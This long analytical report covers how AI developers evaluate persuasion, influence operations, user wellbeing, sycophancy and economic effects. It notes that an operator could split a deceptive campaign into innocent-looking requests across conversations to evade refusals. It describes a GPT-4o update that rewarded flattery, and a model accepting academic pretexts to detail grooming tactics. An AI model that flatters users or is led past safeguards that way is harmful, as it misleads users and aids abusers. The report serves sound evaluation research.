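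Anthropic has a separate test suite for influence operations, in which someone uses fake personas or coordinated accounts to sway the public. It has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. Many of the requests look like office work, such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing copy, and the simulated user gradually reveals the deception. Anthropic sensibly counts partial help as a failure. However, a careful operator would reveal nothing and make each innocent-looking request in a new conversation. No single request would give the model a reason to refuse, so even a model with a perfect score on this suite could help with such a campaign.

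### Treating political sides alike

Anthropic's even-handedness test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task. The prompts in each pair take opposing political positions. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of a higher fuel tax and the other for an essay against it. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the tested model refused. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness and refused 2.1% of the prompts, while Mythos 5 scored 94.9% and refused 5.1%.

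Because the grader is also a Claude model, it may fail to detect a slant that it shares with the model under test. People from different political parties could check a sample of its grades. The test also measures equal treatment rather than accuracy, so a model that writes two equally confident essays gets a high score even when the evidence strongly favours one side.

Part of the improvement came from requests to convince the user of a given position, which Mythos 5.1 treats more evenly than Mythos 5 did. That is fairer, but a model can score well here by arguing equally well for every position, and the score doesn't measure how persuasive it is.

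### The simulated influence campaign

Anthropic's test of campaign ability works like this:

1. Testers use the helpful-only version, because the fully trained model refuses the task.
2. They put it in a mock environment with several social media platforms and give it tools to create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track how the posts perform. Claude models play the people it is trying to influence.
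3. They assign it a campaign lasting several weeks. In the voter suppression scenario, the model has to fake a grassroots movement that lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the polarisation scenario, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture.
4. The environment imposes account bans and limits on posting, as real platforms do, so the model has to adapt to keep the campaign going.
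5. Testers run each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty, which makes 48 runs. The levels differ in the number of fake personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign.
6. They score each run out of 32 and report the median of the eight runs at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
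| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic compares these scores with two tiers of harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work for a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated groups. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. Tier 2 also requires the ability to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing.

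Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The test is saturated, so it no longer distinguishes between models near the threshold. It also used simulated targets, so it cannot show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

Saturation is a good reason to build a harder test, but it is not reassuring, because a model that scores near the maximum may be slightly or far more capable than the test requires. The scores are fairly strong evidence that the model can handle the practical work of running a campaign, at least in a mock environment.

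The simulated audience is a much stronger reason to doubt the results. A Claude model playing a voter has no friends to consult and no daily tasks competing for its attention. Because the campaigner is also a Claude model, the two may rate the same posts as convincing. Real people might scroll past every post, or they might be easier to fool, so the simulation could overstate or understate the campaign's influence.

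"Inconclusive" is therefore a fair description of the evidence, but a developer still has to decide how to respond. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it builds a more realistic test. A stricter policy would treat the threshold as crossed until a better test shows otherwise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says OpenAI has sometimes done this when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold.

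### Experiments on people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The models were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

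The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points on average. These points measure movement along a scale of agreement, not the share of people who changed sides. In one experiment, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift a month after talking to GPT-4o.

The experiments also compared what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
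|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 compared with August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

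Tailoring messages to each voter, which many people fear AI will do, made the least difference to persuasion. Post-training and prompting mattered more than model size, and other people can change both after release, which complicates evaluation. Adding the reply-picking model to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A test with one plain prompt would therefore understate how persuasive a determined campaigner could make the same model.

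### Persuasion and false claims

Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

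The evidence suggests that the false claims did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models pushed to produce many facts most likely make false claims because they run out of true ones.

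A model that persuades people with false claims harms them by leaving them with more false beliefs, but persuasion with good evidence can leave people better informed. A persuasion score is therefore hard to interpret alone. A developer should publish the shift in opinion together with the share of the model's claims that were false.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

A campaign can already hire people to persuade voters, so how much AI adds depends on how persuasive those people are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in a study of 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged typed messages with one or the other without being told which. The human persuaders competed for prizes. They included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and researched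 them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching helped little, if at all. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's lead therefore probably came from getting through more material in the same conversation, not from any special rhetorical skill.

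Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to whether the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A test that asks users whether the model seemed honest would therefore miss most of the false claims.

The AI also changed what people did. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. However, £1 is a small amount, and people may be harder to persuade when deciding how to vote.

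Most of the effect on opinion wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and analyzed answers from 2,782 of them. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

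Developers could run a smaller trial of this kind before a release. Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference of d = 2 points between its new model and the old one, and that people's answers vary with a standard deviation of σ = 20 points. For the usual 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / d² = 7.84 × 800 / 4 = 1,568

or about 3,100 people in total. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so 20 minutes each would cost roughly £12,500. That is very little for a frontier developer, and much less trouble than an eight-week laboratory trial. It would not settle Anthropic's Tier 2, which involves weeks of building trust with people who do not know they are targets, and no ethics board should allow a realistic version of that. But it would replace simulated voters with real ones for at least part of the question.

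### From a conversation to an election result

A small average effect can decide an election if the result is close and the campaign reaches enough people. Suppose a million people vote. A share r of them has a persuasive conversation with an AI, and a share s of those people switches from candidate A to candidate B because of it. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so

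change in the margin = 2 × 1,000,000 × r × s

If a campaign reaches 5% of one million voters and 2% of those switch to its candidate, the margin changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That would overturn a lead of 1,500 votes but not a lead of 10,000, which would require reaching more than a quarter of the electorate. Persuading one of the opponent's supporters to stay at home changes the margin by one vote instead of two, but it may be easier, which is one reason to test voter suppression separately.

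The 2% is an invented figure and shouldn't be inferred from the experiments, which measured agreement with policies, not votes. People tend to hold firmer views about candidates they know than about an unfamiliar policy. Timing also matters because most of the effect fades within months.

Reaching people is probably the harder part. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation about politics took 14 minutes. At that length, reaching 50,000 voters would take almost 12,000 hours of conversation. Unlike human canvassers, an AI can hold those conversations simultaneously and cheaply, but each voter still has to give up 14 minutes, which the participants were paid to do. Outside a study, many people would close the window after the first long message, and platforms can block the accounts that send them. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that the long, fact-filled conversations that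 persuade best may also be the hardest to bring about in real life.

This limit applies less to the developer of a popular chatbot, which already has the audience that a covert campaign lacks. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In the formula, the developer's r is large, so even a tiny s would matter. If rival campaigns all use the same few models, their efforts may partly cancel out, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the models could still favor one side by deciding which positions a model will argue for. This is the best argument for testing whether models are even-handed, and for having someone other than the developer do the testing.

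Labels are unlikely to solve the problem. Research so far has not found that marking a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

### Is manipulation a severe risk?

Developers disagree about whether influence on opinion belongs with the dangers that could stop a release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Its threshold is a model that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. Anthropic's two tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet the EU code and other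 rules, and not from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks.

OpenAI went the other way. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. OpenAI gave these reasons:

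- The framework covers only severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and persuasion does not fit.
- Many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards that record where a piece of content came from.
- OpenAI already bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations.

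A tracked risk also has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion arguably fails the last criterion, since most of its effect fades and voters can change their minds, although a country can't easily rerun an election. The definition of severe harm also largely excludes election interference, because a stolen election might kill nobody and have no obvious financial cost. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

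OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly for the EU code, lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a systemic risk. The framework defines three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

The 2025 decision appears to stand for now. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to a model's break-in at another company and to the hacking ability of OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra, not to persuasion. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged that model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025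 update.

OpenAI is right that monitoring can reveal things a test can't, such as a network of fake accounts and how many people it reaches. But monitoring covers only the company's own service, so it would miss a campaign that runs a retrained open-weight model. It is also a poor way to notice that a model has become more persuasive. Between August 2024 and March 2025, changes in post-training made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims it made by 12.5 points. Both versions had the same name, and the newer one could have influenced ordinary users without any fake accounts for monitoring to detect. Researchers found the increase in persuasiveness by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation with the model, which OpenAI could have done before releasing the update.

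## Measuring effects on users' wellbeing and dependence

Nine minutes with GPT-4o were enough to change people's opinions, so a short experiment could detect the effect. But loneliness and dependence build up over weeks, and may do so without any single harmful answer. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every evening whether she was right in an argument with her sister. Each reply is kind, takes her side and suggests giving it time. After two months she has stopped calling her sister, though a grader would probably have passed any one of the replies.

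In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the harm a single answer can do, the harm of prolonged exposure, and long-term changes in what a person expects of other people. They argue that content moderation and single-answer tests mostly catch only the first. They also cite research in which people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees too readily, became surer they were right and less willing to settle a conflict.

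Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem, because people may enjoy what harms them. The woman would probably give every reply a thumbs-up. Such ratings badly misled OpenAI in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

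OpenAI explained the failure twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much fuller account and describes the training. In post-training, several reward signals rate the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

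Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose training combines two scores, with a weight w on the thumbs:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

Suppose training rewards a weighted average of a main score and users' thumbs ratings, where w is the weight on the thumbs ratings. An honest answer gets 0.9 on the main score and 0.5 from the thumbs ratings, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.1, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.86 to 0.63. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery although nobody chose that as a goal.

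OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users and high-stakes questions | No test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

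None of the experts explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company had to decide whether a vague unease was reason enough not to launch, despite good test results. It launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

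The A/B test was a poor check on this update. Training had just rewarded the model for pleasing users, so a trial that measured whether users were pleased was almost certain to go well. A better test would not depend on approval. For example, testers can ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who already believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its reply.

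After watching early use for two days, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that it needed to act. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Since then OpenAI has promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety testing for future models.

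The withdrawal was quick because anyone could recognise the flattery in a single reply. If the update had instead made people slightly lonelier each month, two days of monitoring would not have detected it.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment in a given week. The last column applies the percentages to a billion users:

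| Sign | Share of weekly users | Out of a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The Decoder, a technology news site, estimated 560,000 people for the first row and 1.2 million for each of the others, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Weekly figures also don't show whether the same people appear every week.

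The estimates are also fragile, because when a detector looks for something rare, its false alarms can outnumber its correct detections even if it is accurate. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger, and the detector correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It flags 1,485 of the users in danger but also 9,985 of the other 998,500, so only about 13% of the people it flags are in danger. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says its figures may change materially, but its announcement gives no error rate.

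Even a perfect count would not show how ChatGPT had affected anyone. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and it may prompt some of them to call a helpline. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

OpenAI's figures for its improvements have the same limit, because they measure the model's answers and don't show whether users became less dependent. After an update on 3 October 2025, clinicians judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. In an automated test of emotional reliance, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 50% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97% for the updated version. The 97% doesn't mean that nearly all clinicians would approve of the answers, since clinicians agreed with each other only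 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

An experiment can separate a chatbot's effects from the reasons people use it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 people. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

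They measured four outcomes by questionnaire:

- loneliness
- time spent with other people
- emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot
- problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

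People who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This doesn't establish that longer use caused these outcomes, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week, for example, might have talked more and felt lonelier as a result.

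The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence. Contrary to a common fear, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed when time of use was held constant, although the differences were small and disappeared among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent. However, the voices also changed how long people talked. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking, holding time constant removes part of that harm from the result.

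Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion app. Its starting measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so it would have missed any change in the first few days.

### Loneliness among young people

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but even a study this large can leave open whether one caused the other.

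Companionship with AI might make young people lonelier, or lonely people might look for it. A third possibility is that something else leads to both. Imagine 1,000 young people, of whom 200 have few people to talk to. In that group 60% use an AI companion and 50% are lonely. Among the other 800, 25% use one and 10% are lonely. Suppose also that the AI has no effect on anyone, so within each group users and non-users are equally lonely. The totals are:

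| | Number | Lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of AI companions | 320 | 80 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 680 | 100 | 15% |

Users can look far lonelier than non-users even if the AI had no effect on them. Surveying 16 million people instead of 16,000 would make the comparison more precise but just as misleading. The Gallup researchers say their findings cannot settle which explanation for the difference is right. Following the same people over time would help show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, but it would not rule out a common cause.

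### What happens when people stop

Researchers can pay adults to stop using AI for a while, though they can hardly assign teenagers to a year of AI companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

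The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The difference remained two weeks after they were allowed to use AI again. Stopping had no significant effect on mood, broader wellbeing or hours worked. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so AI friendships alone cannot explain the effect. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the chatbot.

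An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is too small for most people to notice, but it could matter across a large population. If loneliness follows a bell curve and 10% of people are above a cutoff for severe loneliness, lowering everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations reduces that share to about 8.4%. In a population of a billion, about 16 million fewer people would be severely lonely.

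That figure can't safely be applied to real users. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and estimates well below that size that barely reach statistical significance are often too high. Participants knew which group they were in. They also had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who felt unable to do without it would probably have declined. In the one-day group 26% dropped out, compared with 14% in the two-week group, although correcting for this gave similar results. Even so, the study is better evidence about cause than the link with heavy use in the MIT trial, because participants were randomly assigned to stop using AI.

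### Mental health tests in the September 2026 Claude card

Current system cards mostly measure how a model responds to someone who is already in difficulty. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports these scores:

| Test | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: single risky requests handled safely | 99.30% | 100% |
| Self-harm: appropriate throughout a conversation | 60% | 94% |
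| Disordered eating: single risky requests handled safely | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Disordered eating: appropriate throughout a conversation | No score | No score |

For the conversations about self-harm, Anthropic's policy experts write a character with particular aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that person. The new model scored 60% without the claude.ai system prompt and 94% with it, a gap too large to be chance. The 60% has a margin of error of 14 points, about what one would expect from only 50 conversations. Earlier Claude models scored between 54% and 69%, so it is impossible to tell whether the new one is better or worse. The gap between the two scores matters for companies that build their own apps on the model, because their users don't get the claude.ai system prompt. A companion app with no safety instructions of its own would be closer to 60%.

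The experts' comments on the transcripts are more informative than the scores. The new model was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and it no longer promised unconditionally that crisis lines are confidential. But it sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help, even while urging them to get help. Anthropic partly fixed this by changing the claude.ai system prompt before the launch.

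The experts' review is the only evidence about longer conversations on eating disorders. When users described bingeing or purging, the model was less likely than Mythos 5 to volunteer calorie figures that they might use as a target. It still tended to calculate such figures for people who were restricting what they ate, usually to persuade them to eat more. It had also become more willing to comment on photographs of users' bodies, though less so on claude.ai.

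Unlike the Gallup survey, the child safety tests check whether the model helps someone abuse or exploit children. The model reliably refused openly abusive requests, but in some conversations it accepted an academic or child-protection excuse and described grooming tactics in detail. Anthropic says child-protection literature contains the same information. None of this measures how months of conversation affect a 15-year-old. Anthropic limits claude.ai to adults and requires extra safeguards from companies that serve minors, but a developer whose product is open to teenagers needs a separate evaluation of its effects on them.

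The card's table of contents has no heading for emotional dependence either. The closest result is a remark in the eating disorders review, where the experts found the model less likely to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant.

### Before launch, in a trial and after release

Before launch, a developer can simulate weeks of conversation between the model and one user to check whether the model grows more flattering, goes along with a delusion or discourages contact with friends. Testers should switch memory on and give the simulated user a long history, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI also says signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation, so graders need to read the whole history. If experienced testers say something feels wrong, the developer should delay the launch until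 it knows why.

Measuring how a model affects its users requires a trial with people. A developer could randomly assign consenting adults to the new model, the current one or no chatbot for at least four weeks, and measure loneliness, dependence and time spent with others. The developer could also test versions of the model that differ in only one trait. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned people to the versions and followed them over repeated conversations. A developer could use the same method to find out how much warmth is too much before choosing a model's personality.

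A trial of that size would reveal almost nothing about rare crises. If 0.15% of users show suicidal intent in a week, 1,000 participants would include one or two such users. The formula used earlier for uplift trials gives a sample of about 15,600 people in each group to detect a doubling from 0.15% to 0.30%, even with a perfect detector. With the 99% accurate detector described above, there would be so many false alarms that a doubling of real cases would raise the number of flags by only 13%, and the developer would need about 87,000 people in each group.

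A company with hundreds of millions of users can give the new model to a random 1% of them first and compare them with people who still have the old one. No laboratory study could recruit that many volunteers. This would expose some users to the model's risks before anyone understood them, so the developer should exclude people who have recently shown signs of crisis and decide in advance what result would end the rollout. Clinicians should also check a random sample of flagged conversations from both groups, without knowing which model each person used, because the raw count of flags would barely change, even if the new model were causing harm.

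## Estimating effects on jobs, the economy and the pace of AI research

A developer can give a new model to 1% of its users and compare them with everyone else, but that trial would miss most effects on jobs. A translator may lose work because her clients use the model, even if she never does. Employers may also take years to reorganise, and any test before launch would end long before then.

Before release, the developer can find out which kinds of paid work the model does acceptably, how long it takes and what each attempt costs. Usage of earlier models gives some idea of which occupations will adopt the new one first. The developer can't know whether an employer that saves time will cut staff or take on more work, or how much more customers will buy if prices fall. The three available kinds of measure all describe what a model could do rather than how employers will respond to it.

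### Exposure scores

Exposure scores are the cheapest of these measures, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) discusses what they capture and miss. Researchers split an occupation into tasks, often with the help of a government database, and ask people or a language model which tasks AI could speed up. A common rule counts a task as exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Then

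exposure = exposed tasks / all tasks

If 12 of a payroll clerk's 20 tasks qualify, the occupation scores 60%. A developer can score every occupation this way before the model finishes training.

But raters can score tasks from short descriptions without running the model, so the score is only as accurate as their guesses. This simple version also gives a task that fills half the week the same weight as one that comes up twice a year. Most importantly, it doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. An architect might also score 60% and use the model to draw plans faster and win more clients, while the payroll clerk's employer might close half the department.

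### GDPval

Evaluators can test a model on professional tasks instead of guessing how well it would do them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The model has to produce what a client or manager would expect to receive, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and experts compare its version with a professional's without knowing which is which.

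In October 2025, the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of the experts. More reasoning effort, background information and better supporting software raised the scores, so a developer should publish its settings with its results.

A GDPval task starts from a clear request with the necessary files attached. In an office, someone has to work out what the client wants, notice missing figures and revise the draft after a complaint. The score, which is the share of comparisons a model wins, also doesn't measure how bad its failures are. Losing because of a clumsy layout counts the same as losing because the model invented a number in the accounts.

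### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. The index is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six of its 240 projects (2.5%). The best models of the time had come close to expert quality on GDPval, but a whole project offers many more chances to go wrong than a single GDPval task. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore raise the index sharply. If a project has 20 steps and one bad step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 83% of the time will complete about 2.4% of projects, while one that gets each step right 96% of the time will complete 44%.

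Such a jump has since occurred. Anthropic's announcement of its November models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable's score is about 6 points, so chance can't explain its lead.

The brief is fixed, so the agent never has to negotiate with a client or agree on changes halfway through. The index also covers only remote work that produces something a client can download, which leaves out nursing, plumbing and most management work.

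### Why 41.3% of projects is not 41.3% of jobs

The index counts every project equally, regardless of length. If the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed would each take a freelancer 8 hours, and the other 141 would each take 40, the completed projects would account for only 12% of the total hours. The projects are also not a random sample of work in the economy, or even of one person's job. An illustrator whose client now makes simple banners with AI may still do the difficult illustrations, talk to printers and chase invoices.

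Failures cost money too, because someone has to discover them. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an attempt by the agent costs $10 and checking the result costs $40. A client who tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer when it fails, pays on average

cost = 10 + 40 + (1 − success rate) × 200

| Success rate | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $245 |
| 21% | $208 |
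| 41.3% | $167 |

With these invented prices, an agent saves money only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. One that succeeds 20% of the time costs more than using no agent, and one that succeeds 40% of the time saves about a sixth. An evaluator should look for the break-even rate in each kind of work, because demand for freelancers could change little for years and then fall quickly once models pass it. If checking takes as long as doing the work, which may be true of a legal opinion, models may never pass it.

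Even then, lower prices may create work. If clients order twice as many animations because each costs half as much, animators may be as busy as before. No test of the model can measure how clients will respond to lower prices.

### The lag between ability and economic effect

A high score on these measures doesn't mean employers will soon use the model or earn more from it. Models may do well on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for years before national productivity visibly improves.

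If that happens, a sceptic could conclude that the benchmarks measure something employers don't need. That conclusion would have some merit, but economic figures also come out late. Figures for the third quarter of 2026 stop at the end of September, so they can't include any effect of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

Companies also need time before a model's abilities save them money. They have to connect the model to their records, decide who is liable for its mistakes, retrain staff and wait for existing contracts to end. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because owners first had to rearrange their buildings to suit the motors.

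Small gains are hard to see in national statistics as well. Suppose 20% of employees use AI at work every day. If each of them got through 5% more work and nobody else gained anything, national output per hour would rise by

0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

Spread over two years, that is 0.5 percentage points a year, which could easily be hidden by normal variation in productivity growth. Weak productivity figures are therefore good evidence that there has been no large effect so far, but they are a poor guide to the next few years.

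To improve its forecast, a developer could offer the model early to a random half of the companies on a waiting list, then compare hours, output and hiring in the two halves. A few months of results would cover only early adopters, but they would still be more useful than another exposure score.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies have adopted AI faster than most other companies. If a model helps its developer build the next one sooner, everyone else has less time to prepare for the next model's abilities. If AI research moved twice as fast as usual, a hacking ability that defenders expected in two years would arrive in one. Faster AI research therefore affects society even if only a few thousand employees use the model for it.

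METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, studied the pace of AI research at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026 by reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

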